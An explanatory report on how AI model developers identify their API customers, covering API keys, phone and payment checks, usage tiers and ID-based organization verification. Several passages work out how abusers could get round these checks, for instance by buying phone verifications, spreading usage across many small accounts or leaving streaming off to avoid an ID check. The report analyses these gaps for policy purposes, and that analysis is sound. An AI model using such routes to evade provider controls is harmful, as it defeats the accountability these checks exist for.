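# Identity checks for customers of frontier AI model APIs

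## What does it take to know who is behind an API request?

Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, and sell access to them. Some customers use a finished product such as a chat app. Others connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), an internet address that accepts text from a program and returns the model's answer. Model developers usually vet these API customers to some degree, asking for anything from a working email address to a photograph of a government ID. These checks are tested hardest when someone has used the model to write malware or run a scam and the developer has to work out from its logs who that was.

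### From an end user to the model and back

If a four-person firm runs a tutoring app with 5,000 pupils, the firm is the API customer because it holds the account and pays for the requests. The pupils are its end users.

According to Anthropic's *API overview*, the firm needs an account and an API key to connect its app to Anthropic's models. At OpenAI, the account is an "organization". According to OpenAI's *Production best practices*, the organization's name is only a label shown on screen, and a separate ID distinguishes one organization from another. Members are either owners, who manage billing and membership, or readers, who can send requests.

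An API key is a secret string that the customer's software attaches to every request. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* describes it as a unique code that identifies a customer's requests, and warns that anyone who takes the key can make requests on the customer's behalf. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore tell customers to keep the key on their own server. Anyone who visits a webpage can read a key in that page's code, as Anthropic's *Authentication* points out.

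When a pupil types a question about fractions, the app sends it to the firm's server, which identifies the pupil from the login. The server adds the firm's instructions and key, then sends the request to the model developer. The developer checks the key, runs the model and returns the answer to the server, which passes it to the pupil. The reply includes a few identifiers. OpenAI's *API Overview* lists a unique ID for the request and the organization associated with it; Anthropic adds the workspace, a subdivision of the account. Unless the firm adds information about the pupil, the model developer sees only one customer sending many questions about fractions.

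Anthropic also lets apps on Apple devices call its API directly, without going through the firm's server. Each installation proves that it is a genuine copy of the registered app and gets a token that lasts an hour, and Anthropic bills the usage to the firm. This check does not identify the person using the app.

### The chain of links

Traceability means how far, and how reliably, someone can follow a request back to an account, a company and a person. It helps to think of a chain: request, key, account, payer, legal entity, natural person, end user. ("Natural person" is the lawyers' term for a human being, as opposed to a company.)

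Tracing a request to a key, and the key to an account, is nearly automatic. A request without a valid credential gets no answer, and the model developer issued the key, so it has a record of the account the key belongs to. Whether the key also identifies a particular person depends on its type. In Anthropic's system, a personal key acts as one user and stops working when that user loses access to the organization. A service account key acts as a piece of software. An older type, the workspace key, acts as "No one" and keeps working after the person who created it has left. If the four founders of the tutoring firm share one key, it still identifies the firm's account but not which founder sent a request. OpenAI's *Can I share my API key?* warns that sharing obscures usage tracking.

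The payer may be yet another person or company. A founder may have paid for the first month with a personal card. Larger customers can combine the bills of several sub-organizations, as OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* mentions, so the account that sends a request may not be the one that pays the invoice.

The next step is to identify the legal entity, which takes a different kind of evidence because the model developer does not issue company registrations and has to rely on what the customer provides. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023), since superseded, a person who signed up on behalf of a company simply stated that they had the authority to bind it. Even a correct company name does not show which person is meant. In the tutoring firm, one founder may have opened the account, another may run the server that holds the key, and a third may own most of the shares.

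Identifying the party before the end user on the list does not identify the end user. Knowing the names of all four founders does not help the model developer identify the pupil. The firm's own login records connect the pupil to the request, and the model developer can make that connection only if the firm shares information. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, distinguishes the developer who trains a model from the deployer who builds on it and the user who sends queries, and treats each as a possible adversary. Industry terminology blurs these roles. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the "user" of its API may be the developer of an application or the person using that application.

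Each link can fail while others hold. If a thief copies the tutoring firm's key from a webpage where it was carelessly exposed, the key, account, payer and company are all genuine, but none of them leads to the thief. A man with a real passport could open an account for a company that does not exist. Another firm might know each pupil's full name from school records while the model developer knows only the firm's webmail address. If the customer buys through a cloud platform or a reseller, another company's records stand between the developer and the customer. A developer's claim that it "verifies its customers" therefore means little unless one knows which link it verifies.

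### A name, a returning customer and a consequence

An identity check can serve three purposes, and it can achieve one without the others. Identification means learning the customer's name. Continuity means recognizing the same customer when they return. Accountability means that someone can impose a consequence on the customer.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a pseudonymous identifier in its *Glossary* as one that is meaningless in itself but lets a service associate several interactions with a single subscriber. In its digital identity guidelines, NIST accepts anonymous or pseudonymous accounts for services that do not need confidence in a person's real-life identity. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021), a study of online communities that produce shared information, reviews earlier research and concludes that even lightweight identifiers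 can help a community enforce its norms.

How far a user can be held accountable depends on who knows the user's name. *Identification for Accountability vs Privacy* (Pope and Goodell, 2022) compares several cases. A bank's customer number means nothing outside the bank, but the bank took the client's full details at registration, so an authority can trace a payment by asking the bank. A website's cookie lets the site recognize a returning visitor and hold the visitor to account, but only on that site. A new identifier for every transaction provides no accountability. A gambling site may know only a player number and an age, while the outside service that vouched for the age knows who the player is. An API account can resemble either the bank's customer number or the cookie, depending on what the model developer collected at signup. The tutoring firm's pupils are like the gambler, because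 someone other than the company that runs the model has their names.

Knowing a customer's name is not enough to hold them accountable either. In computer security, *Distributed Security* (2026) divides accountability into detecting misbehavior, attributing it to someone and punishing them. A model developer may have verified a customer's name but be unable to pursue them because the courts in their country will not help. It can also punish a customer without knowing their name by closing their account, though this is only effective if a new account is hard to get.

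### Four tests for any check

The first question about an identity check is who or what it identifies. NIST's definition of an identifier covers an individual, a device or a session, and a check in the chain above might also identify a payment card or a company. The most important distinction here is between an identity and an entity, as defined in *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026). An identity is whatever a system treats as a distinct participant, such as an account, and an entity is the party that controls it. One entity may control many identities.

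NIST calls personal details that nobody has checked a "claimed identity". Validation confirms that the details and documents are authentic and belong to a real identity, and verification confirms that the applicant is the person they describe. A stolen passport passes validation but should fail verification, because it describes someone other than the applicant. A company name typed into a signup form has not been validated or verified.

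The third question is how hard it is to get a false or replacement identity. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts John Douceur's result that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, no system can prevent this except under unrealistic assumptions. A model developer has the advantage of being the central authority over its own accounts, but it depends on phone companies, banks and governments for evidence of identity. The same paper summarizes Friedman and Resnick's finding that where pseudonyms are easy to replace, everyone has to distrust newcomers, including the honest ones.

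A service that demands a phone number for each account can easily overestimate what an attacker pays for many accounts. Suppose a number costs K and supports up to m accounts, and every account has a further cost c that cannot be shared. With a separate number for each, g accounts cost g(K + c). Maleki and colleagues show that with sharing they cost K⌈g/m⌉ + gc, where the brackets mean rounding up. With invented prices of 50 cents a number, 10 cents of other costs and five accounts per number, a hundred accounts cost $20, while the service expected $60. Using published prices for phone verification, they find that a per-account estimate overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also cite an earlier study of Google accounts, in which 58% of the abusive accounts used numbers that supported five or more accounts. A low enough cap on accounts per number removes the discount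 and doesn't affect a customer with one account. The model covers accounts that exist at the same time and leaves out reuse of a number over time, as when a banned customer returns, so the price of a replacement account needs its own estimate.

Finally, the record of the request, the record of the customer, and the link between them must all last until someone needs to trace the request. Even a perfect passport check can't help trace a request whose log entry no longer exists. Small design choices affect which records survive. For example, when a customer deletes a key, Anthropic archives it and continues to list it, so its entry remains after deletion.

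### What "know your customer" means

Writers on AI policy often borrow the banking term "know your customer" (KYC) and sometimes use it for any identity check, but in banking it covers much more. The rule for US banks has four parts, set out in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. A bank must identify its customers and verify who they are. When a company opens an account, the bank must also identify and verify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns 25 percent or more and an individual who controls the company. The bank must understand the purpose of the relationship well enough to build a risk profile. Finally, it must keep monitoring, report suspicious transactions and update its information according to risk.

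The international standard, reproduced in *Recommendation 10* by the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF), bans anonymous accounts and those in obviously fictitious names. Banks must obtain reliable evidence of identity from an independent source and check that anyone acting for a customer is authorized to do so. If a bank cannot complete these steps, it must refuse the account or end the relationship. Of the links in the chain, KYC covers the account, the company and the people who run and own it. Its general duties do not extend to the customer's own customers, so the same rules applied to the tutoring firm would not cover the pupils.

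Ansari rates "authenticated account identity and request tracing" as already available from the major providers, but states that this is not full KYC. Ansari also sees a practical problem with applying KYC to APIs, because the traffic consists of huge numbers of small requests, often generated by software.

### Why model developers check, and how they began

Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* lists the reasons the research firm expected OpenAI to have for verifying organizations that wanted its latest models: blocking malicious developers and those from hostile countries, enforcing usage limits, protecting the models from intellectual property theft, and connecting real identities to harmful prompts that slip past the safeguards. These are an analyst's guesses, though sensible ones, and they require knowing different things about customers.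 To enforce a ban, the model developer needs to recognize a returning customer but doesn't need a name. Complying with sanctions and export law requires knowing where customers are and who owns them. Preventing copying requires knowing who ends up with the model's answers. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) clarified its restrictions on using its models' output to train substitutes for them.

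OpenAI's earliest checks examined the planned use more than the applicant's identity. OpenAI (2020) launched its API on June 11, 2020 as a private beta with models from the GPT-3 family, and developers had to request access. By September it limited access to approved customers and use cases, and reviewed every application before it could go live. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the application was, how the applicant would deal with misuse, and who the end users were. The contact section of one OpenAI review form asked for a name, the account's email address, a LinkedIn profile and a company. Applicants without a profile could write "N/A", and those without a company could write "Personal Usage". Unless a reviewer looked up these details, they were claimed identities in NIST's sense.

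This was slow work for a growing business. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reported that more than 300 apps and tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 by March 2021. On November 18, 2021, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waitlist for developers in supported countries, which did not include Cuba, Iran or Russia, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). New users now only had to submit an email address, according to the news report *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021), though OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live. In March 2022, the company explained that it had grown more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. By then it had stopped hundreds of actors, some of whom were promoting dubious medical products.

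OpenAI dropped the review within a year. From October 25, 2022, developers no longer had to wait for approval, according to a changelog entry quoted in the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*. They could launch as soon as they submitted a registration form, provided they complied with OpenAI's policies and sent an ID for each end user. The registration requirement ended on November 9, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025). OpenAI would instead monitor for violations by automated and manual means. In a notice quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, it predicted that this would prevent misuse more effectively and create less friction for developers. From then on, the tutoring firm could have opened an account and started serving pupils without first registering what its app did.

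## What do open signup and usage tiers reveal about a customer?

In December 2026 a customer can still open an API account with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google without speaking to anyone. The company collects contact details, often tests a phone number, and takes a payment from anyone who wants more than free access. It also assigns the account a usage tier, which limits how much it may spend and how fast it may send requests. None of these steps involves checking a passport or a company register, although access to some models requires that kind of verification at every tier.

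### From email address to payment card

Suppose one of the tutoring firm's founders opens the account with an email address or through an outside account, such as one with Google. The mail provider can confirm that the person logging in today controls the same mailbox as last week, but it may not know her name. The model developer has the address and whatever name she typed. An address on the firm's own domain is better evidence, because whoever runs the domain must have created the mailbox. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to tell an employer that someone has opened an account with one of the employer's addresses, which can alert people who know her. OpenAI also collects a date of birth, another "claimed" detail in NIST's sense.

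The phone number is harder to make up. OpenAI doesn't generally require one to open an account, but it does before a customer creates their first API key, according to its *What does phone verification look like?*. OpenAI sends a code by text message or, in twelve countries, by WhatsApp, and the customer enters it on the website. Later keys don't require another check. OpenAI refuses landlines, premium numbers and internet-based (VoIP) numbers because it associates them with more fraud and abuse. Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* describes a similar check for everyone who creates a Claude account, and Anthropic accepts only numbers from countries where it offers its service.

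OpenAI and Anthropic both allow three accounts per phone number. OpenAI counts every past use of the number, by anyone, according to its *How many times can I use the same phone number*. The main exception is that when a consumer deletes their ChatGPT account, OpenAI removes the number from its system after 30 days, unless it had disabled the account for breaking the rules. Anthropic will unlink a number from an old account on request, and the number can then verify a new one. OpenAI's rule is better at catching a banned customer who comes back with the same phone.

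Google limits the number of accounts per phone number too. Google's *Verify your account* suggests that people who reach the limit use the number of a friend or family member. This is reasonable advice if the aim is to slow mass registration, but it would defeat a check meant to identify anyone. Identifying the founder from her number would be up to the phone company, which may not know who she is either, because not every country requires ID to buy a SIM card. The model developer knows only that someone could read a text message sent to that number on a particular day. Some numbers don't belong to any one person. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) examines shared numbers whose incoming messages appear on public websites.

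Paying for API access involves a bank. New OpenAI API customers prepay for credits, with a minimum purchase of $5 (OpenAI, *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*). A new card can also trigger a temporary $5 hold, which OpenAI reverses within seven days (OpenAI, *Understanding a temporary $5 API authorization hold*). Anthropic asks customers about their organization and planned use before it takes their payment details (Anthropic, *I have created an account in Console*). In July 2026, the IT company Classmethod had to buy credits before it could create a key in Anthropic's Console (Classmethod, 2026).

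Some customers can start using an API without adding a card. Google puts new accounts on a free tier, and customers link a billing account and prepay only when they want higher limits or more advanced models. Anthropic gives subscribers to some Claude plans monthly API credits, which they can claim without adding a payment method to the API account, so the payment records are tied to the subscription.

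Banks must follow customer due diligence rules, so the bank that issued the founder's card should have checked who she was. The model developer benefits from that check only indirectly, because it has payment details and a list of transactions while the evidence of her identity stays with the bank. A successful charge shows that the bank accepted the card, but the person using it may not be the cardholder. If the card is stolen, the payment records are genuine but lead to the victim.

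Prepayment also removes one commercial reason to know the customer, because a company that sells credits in advance doesn't have to track customers down to collect what they owe. Anthropic offers monthly invoices only to organizations that arrange them with its sales team, so the customers who have dealt with its staff are often the ones who could owe it money.

The last items are collected automatically. When the founder visits the website, her browser sends details of her device and an IP address, which identifies her internet connection. OpenAI uses the address to estimate the general area she is in. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also lists her internet provider and time zone. Her internet provider knows which subscriber had the address at a given time, but the model developer does not. API requests reveal even less, because the tutoring app sends them from the firm's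 server, whose IP address probably belongs to a hosting company. The developer sees the founder's own connection only when she logs in to manage the account.

The provider relies partly on the country the customer claims and partly on what it can infer from her phone number's country code, her card's issuing country, and her IP address's approximate location. These can disagree for innocent reasons, for example if she is traveling.

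### The price of a verified phone number

The phone check proves only that someone could read one text message. Sellers who control large numbers of SIM cards or virtual numbers charge a fee to receive the code for a customer.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index to track these prices. They identified seventeen sellers, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. Every day, the index collects prices and stock levels from a handful of these for each combination of country and online platform, and weights the average price by the number of verifications on offer. According to its *Methodology*, the index covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and regions at launch. OpenAI is one of the platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, is based on a year of this data.

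The average phone verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia over the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. It cost 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. American and British numbers are among the cheapest, so a model developer that accepts numbers only from supported countries doesn't make verification much more expensive.

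Prices also vary more than tenfold between platforms, from a global average of 8 cents for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp, so these averages are a poor guide to the price for any one model developer. Purchased verifications may also fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If a buyer had to pay for every failed attempt, a 26-cent verification would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and 29 cents from the second. The researchers attribute much of the difference to virtual numbers, which many platforms have learned to block. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably raise the price of verification by refusing VoIP numbers.

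The cap of three accounts per number probably does less. Anton Dek, who co-led the research, points out that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the cost of the card from verifications on popular platforms and profit from selling the rest. This is the cost-sharing that Maleki and colleagues model, except that it happens across companies. OpenAI can count the OpenAI accounts verified with a number, but it can't see the Anthropic, Uber and Tinder accounts verified with the same SIM card.

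In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues followed the market for phone-verified Google accounts for ten months. They bought 4,695 accounts from sellers and, with Google's help, examined another 300,000. The accounts cost 8.5 to 50 cents each. All 2,217 accounts in the first batch worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month.

During the study, the market price of accounts fell by 30 to 40% as sellers exploited free VoIP numbers and short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. Google then restricted registrations through the phone carriers that abusers used most, and the price returned to its earlier level. Sellers moved to other carriers. One carrier had supplied 80% of the accounts before the change, but only 12% of those the researchers bought afterwards. The restrictions also affected honest users, because at least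 91% of registrations through the most abused non-VoIP carriers were legitimate.

These prices are more than a decade old. The study also found that abusers typically had access to a phone number for less than an hour, compared with about a month for ordinary users, which can make abusers hard to trace. (Ordinary users keep their numbers much longer than a month, so the second figure probably reflects how the researchers measured it.) An investigator who looks up an abuser's number a few weeks later may find a seller, a new subscriber or nobody. Phone checks therefore don't add a reliable link to a person, but they do make bulk registration more expensive. Thomas and colleagues estimate that phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as accounts without the check.

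### How usage tiers work

Once the account is open, the tutoring firm's usage tier determines two limits. A spending limit caps its bill, usually for the month. A rate limit caps how many requests and tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) it can use per minute. The table gives the published tiers in December 2026.

| Company | Tier | How a customer reaches it | Spending limit |
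|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Free | Be in a supported country | $100 a month |
| | Build | Buy $5 of credits in total | $500 a month |
| | Launch | Buy $100 of credits in total | $5,000 a month |
| | Grow | Buy $500 of credits in total | $200,000 a month |
| Anthropic | Start | Automatic assignment | $500 a month |
| | Build | Automatic assignment | $1,000 a month |
| | Scale | Automatic assignment | $200,000 a month |
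| Google | Free | Have an active project or free trial | Not applicable |
| | Tier 1 | Link a billing account | $250 |
| | Tier 2 | Pay $100 and wait 3 days from first payment | $2,000 |
| | Tier 3 | Pay $1,000 and wait 30 days from first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 |

OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes the simplest system, in which an organization moves up automatically when its total purchases reach the next threshold. Previously, organizations also had to wait. A table in the forum thread *How to move up in Usage Tiers* shows five paid tiers. The second and third required at least 7 days since the first successful payment, the fourth required 14 days, and the fifth required 30 days and $1,000 in payments. The top tier's monthly limit was $10,000, one-twentieth of today's limit.

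A waiting period is useful because fraud takes time to come to light. A cardholder may not notice a strange charge until the next statement, and until then an account that paid with a stolen card looks like any other new customer. OpenAI has kept a weaker version of this protection. It also gives each account a "trust tier", which depends on its usage and payment history and limits how much credit it can hold at once. A new customer may therefore be unable to buy $500 of credits on the first day. If someone later disputes a payment, OpenAI removes the same amount of credit from the account, but the customer may have already spent it.

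Anthropic has moved in the other direction. In September 2025 its top tier required $400 of spending, according to Willison (2025) in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*. Deposits and purchases no longer move a customer up, apart from a small exception for organizations on the Team plan, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* Anthropic's *Rate limits* states that the company assigns tiers based on usage history and "account standing", but does not define the latter. New organizations may start in an Evaluation tier below the three in the table. Anthropic describes this tier as a way to prevent fraud and abuse. Customers who already use at least half of their limits can ask for higher ones.

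This makes it harder to gain trust quickly by spending money. A fraudster with $500 can reach OpenAI's top tier once the credit limits allow it, but at Anthropic the same person has to behave like an ordinary customer for an unknown length of time. The disadvantage is that honest customers can't tell exactly what they need to do either.

Google bases upgrades on both spending and time, and in rare cases refuses one even when a customer meets both conditions. It counts everything the billing account has spent on Google Cloud, including on services unrelated to AI. If the tutoring firm had hosted its website there for three years, Google would have a long record of payments before the firm sent its first request to a model.

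All three companies set limits per organization or project, so creating more API keys doesn't raise them. Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a token bucket, in which the tokens are permits, not pieces of text. For example, a bucket might hold 60 permits and gain one every second. Each request uses a permit, and a request that arrives when the bucket is empty gets an error. The customer can send a short burst but must then slow to the refill rate. A smaller bucket with the same refill rate allows the same traffic over an hour but a smaller burst.

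### How many small accounts equal one large one?

At OpenAI, an account in the Build tier can send a million tokens a minute to the most capable models, and an account in the Grow tier can send 40 million. Forty Build accounts therefore have the same peak capacity as one Grow account. They cost less to set up, since forty $5 purchases come to $200, while the Grow tier requires $500. With three accounts per phone number, they would need 14 numbers. Even if each account needed its own verification, at the average American price of 26 cents, verifying all forty would cost $10.40.

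Over a whole month, the spending limit matters more than the rate limit. At an invented price of $2 per million tokens, a Build account running at full speed would reach its $500 limit in a little over four hours. A Grow account, running forty times as fast, would take almost 42 hours to reach its $200,000 limit. Matching a Grow account's monthly usage would take 400 Build accounts and 134 phone numbers. The initial purchases for those accounts would total $2,000, which is small next to the $200,000 that the tokens would cost either way.

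The same calculation for the other companies gives these results:

| Lowest standard paid tier compared with highest | Accounts needed to match peak capacity | Accounts needed to match spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Build and Grow | 40 | 400 |
| Anthropic, Start and Scale | 8 | 400 |
| Google, Tier 1 and Tier 3 | 20 | 80 to 400 or more |

The figure of 8 for Anthropic is for Claude Fable 5.2, and the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is 5. Accounts in the Evaluation tier have lower limits that Anthropic doesn't publish, so a network of brand-new accounts would need to be larger. For Google, the first column compares how much an account may spend in ten minutes ($10 in Tier 1 and $200 in Tier 3), though Google applies this limit only to some accounts. Anthropic doesn't count text it has stored from an earlier request, so its limits are effectively higher for customers who repeatedly send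 the same long instructions. If 80% of the input is stored text, the effective limit is five times as high.

OpenAI has greatly raised the token limits for its smallest paid accounts. Before September 2025, according to Willison, an account in the lowest paid tier could send 30,000 tokens a minute to GPT-5, and one in the highest tier could send 40 million. Matching one top-tier account would have taken 1,334 lowest-tier accounts. OpenAI then raised the lower limit to 500,000, which reduced the number to 80, and for its current models the number is 40. The higher limits help a startup with a sudden rush of pupils, but they also mean that someone trying to get around the top tier's requirements needs far fewer accounts.

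A limit on each account limits each customer only if the model developer can tell which accounts belong to the same customer. In Maleki and colleagues' terms, forty accounts are forty identities but may be one entity. If the developer notices that the accounts share a card or a device, it can treat them as one customer, and the calculation above no longer applies. If it doesn't notice, the tiers only add paperwork, which operators of fraudulent account networks have been willing to do.

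How well usage tiers protect against misuse depends on the kind of misuse. Low limits hinder someone who wants to copy a model's abilities, because that takes millions of answers. But someone who wants help with one piece of malware may need only a few dozen requests, which a single account with $5 of credit can cover. Tiers offer almost no protection in that case, so the record of who opened the account matters more than its limits.

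### From the account to a name

Suppose a model developer traces a batch of scam messages to the tutoring firm's account. The only name it can look up is the one given at signup, which no one has checked, though it also has the email address, the phone number that received the code, the payments, and the IP addresses and devices used to log in.

With this record, the developer can still close the account and watch for the same phone number, card or device in new ones. OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to keep data about banned accounts for this purpose. A customer who wants to return unnoticed has to replace every detail that the developer compares. A phone number is cheap to replace, as the Cambridge prices show, and a new email address costs almost nothing. A working payment card is usually harder to get, because a bank has to issue it to somebody. Recognizing a returning customer therefore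 depends heavily on payment details, and it is hardest on free tiers, where the developer may not have any.

An investigator who wants a verified name has to get it from another institution. The bank can identify the cardholder, the phone company may be able to identify the subscriber, and the internet provider can identify whose connection was used. The payment trail is usually the best source because the bank does its own checks. But a stolen card leads to its owner, and the sellers in the Cambridge study also route web traffic through mobile networks to disguise its origin. The three institutions may therefore correctly identify three different people, none of whom wrote the scam messages.

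A long payment history makes some of these problems less likely. If a card has paid the firm's bills for a year without a dispute, it probably isn't stolen, and the cardholder probably knows who uses the account. A customer's tier is only loosely related to payment history. To reach OpenAI's Grow tier, which allows spending of up to $200,000 a month, an organization has to show that it can buy $500 of credits, but it doesn't have to prove its name.

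## What does organization verification prove?

In April 2025 OpenAI started asking some API customers for a government ID before giving them access to its newest models. It labeled customers who passed "Verified Organizations", but the only document it required was an individual's ID. One of the tutoring firm's founders could have passed by photographing her passport, and OpenAI would have had no official evidence that the firm existed. OpenAI has since added a separate check for businesses, and Anthropic now has checks for both people and businesses.

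### How the ID check works

OpenAI said it introduced verification to "mitigate unsafe use of AI" because a small minority of developers had broken its usage policies (Singh, 2025, *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*). Singh suggests that OpenAI may also have wanted to prevent copying, because the company had been investigating whether a group linked to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek took large amounts of data through the API in late 2024.

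Analysts disagreed mildly about how much to expect from OpenAI's organization verification. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025), the technology consultant Sean McHale compared it to the KYC rules for cryptocurrency, while Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called it a "baby step". Litan's description is more accurate, since KYC in banking involves much more than checking one person's ID.

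A developer described the verification process in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*. The organization needed a payment method on file, even if it had already bought credits. A link in its settings then led to Persona, a company that checks IDs for other businesses. According to Persona's general description, quoted in the same thread, the user photographs the ID, and Persona compares the details on it with official databases and other information from the user. The user then takes one or more selfies. Software checks that they show a live person and compares the face with the photo on the ID.

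NIST calls the document checks validation and the face comparison verification. OpenAI doesn't always compare faces. Its current rules, in *API Organization Verification*, require a physical ID and a device that can photograph it "and, if requested, a selfie". Without a selfie, a pass shows that somebody had an acceptable document in hand, but nobody has compared that person's face with the portrait.

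The ID must be an unexpired original that shows a full name, a date of birth and a portrait. Passports, driver's licenses, national ID cards, residence permits and employment authorization cards all qualify. Student cards, bank cards, photocopies and scans don't. OpenAI also refuses digital IDs, even government-issued ones such as mobile driver's licenses.

OpenAI was already using Persona to check new signups against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). This screening is separate from organization verification. It usually relies on a name that nobody has verified, so a sanctioned person who types a different name may not match any list.

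### What OpenAI withheld from unverified customers

OpenAI has only ever required the ID check for particular models and features, not for the whole API. The features include streaming, which sends an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing it, and reasoning summaries, which condense the steps the model worked through before answering. OpenAI offers the summaries because it doesn't show the raw reasoning.

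The release dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The restrictions come from OpenAI's guides and from help text, error messages and staff replies on its developer forum.

| Model released | Model | Restriction for unverified organizations |
|---|---|---|
| April 16, 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | No access for most organizations in tiers 1 to 3; no reasoning summaries; no streaming of o3 |
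| April 23, 2025 | gpt-image-1 | No access for some organizations, including at least one in the top tier |
| June 10, 2025 | o3-pro | No access in tiers 1 to 3 |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | No streaming; no reasoning summaries |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 | No reasoning summaries |
| September 8, 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 | May have no access |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | May have no reasoning summaries |

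The first restrictions exempted some customers with a good record. OpenAI's support staff said in the forum thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken* that o3 and o4-mini were open to verified organizations and to members of "trust groups". These members were typically organizations in the top two of the five usage tiers that also met other requirements, such as a mature account and a good billing record. A help text quoted in *03 api access generates a 404 (Not Found) error* gave a similar exemption for o3-pro.

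OpenAI accepted a payment history in place of an ID, although payments don't give it a verified name. Some of the customers with the highest limits could therefore use o3 without anyone at their firm showing an ID.

The exemption didn't cover everything. One top-tier customer reported in *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?* that he could send ordinary requests to o3 but got an error when he tried to stream the answers. *Gpt-images-1 403* quotes an error that another top-tier customer got from the image model. OpenAI replaced the five tiers with three in October 2026, and its current verification rules don't list an exemption for any of them.

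OpenAI let unverified organizations send ordinary requests to GPT-5 but restricted streaming, which puzzled developers in the thread *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini*. Their experiences varied, and one still got the error after turning streaming off. Streaming doesn't change how useful or dangerous the text of an answer is. One possible reason for the restriction is that a model developer can check a complete answer before releasing it, whereas users see part of a streamed answer before the rest has been generated. The restriction also puts pressure on companies with interactive products, such as the tutoring firm, which would have a strong incentive to verify because its pupils would otherwise see nothing until each answer was finished.

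The limit on reasoning summaries is easier to understand. OpenAI's forum staff confirmed it for the GPT-5 models in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, and a current OpenAI guide says customers may need to complete verification before using summaries with its latest reasoning models. The guide gives "safe deployment" as the reason, but it also describes other limits on reusing a model's hidden reasoning as safeguards against distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Detailed reasoning summaries would also be useful for distillation.

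Image generation had the broadest restriction. When OpenAI released gpt-image-1, it warned in *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) that some developers might need to complete organization verification before they could use the model at all. OpenAI's *Image generation* gives the same warning for the company's newer image models.

An ID check helps investigators much less when it covers only some of a model's features than when it covers the whole model. In August 2025, OpenAI required an ID check to stream GPT-5's answers, but someone who wanted the model to help write malware could avoid the check by leaving streaming off and waiting a little longer for the answer. The log of that request would lead investigators to an unverified account.

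### From one document to one person

At first, OpenAI let each ID document verify only one organization every 90 days. One customer who had verified a personal account couldn't then verify his business, and OpenAI's support staff told him to try another ID or wait.

By August 2026, OpenAI had changed the rule so that a person could verify only one account or organization and could not verify another later. To enforce this, OpenAI has to recognize a person who returns with a different document. OpenAI warns on its help page that multiple attempts may lead to blocked access, but doesn't explain how it detects them.

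The change makes a network of verified accounts much more expensive. Forty Build accounts match the peak capacity of one top-tier account. Under the old rule, ten IDs could have verified all forty in 270 days, with ten accounts verified on the first day and ten more after each 90-day wait. The new rule requires forty people. In Maleki and colleagues' formula, the number of accounts that can share one credential has fallen to one, so sharing no longer lowers the cost per account. But the operator needs these people only for restricted models and features, and forty unverified accounts are as useful as before for everything else.

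The new rule also makes it harder for a banned customer to return. Under the old rule, the person who verified a banned organization could in principle have verified its replacement three months later. Now that person has already used their only verification. The limit also affects an honest founder who leaves to start a second company, who may have to ask a colleague to verify it.

An organization can fail verification even with a valid ID. In 2025, OpenAI's support staff said that customers would see an "unable to verify" error if their organization had tripped an "integrity flag". A pass at that time therefore reflected OpenAI's opinion of the account as well as the ID. Staff could make exceptions in rare cases then, but the current rules don't allow manual overrides. Customers who fail keep the access they already have.

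### Checking the business

For its newer business check, OpenAI asks for the organization's legal name, exactly as it appears in official records, and its current address. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents, and proof that the applicant is authorized to complete the check. It may compare the answers with business registers or tax records and screen the organization for legal and other risks.

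Some products require the business check, some the identity check, and some both. Advertisers on OpenAI's services, for example, need only the business check. A customer can therefore be "verified" when OpenAI has only looked up a company or only matched a living person to an ID. Approval for one product or organization doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

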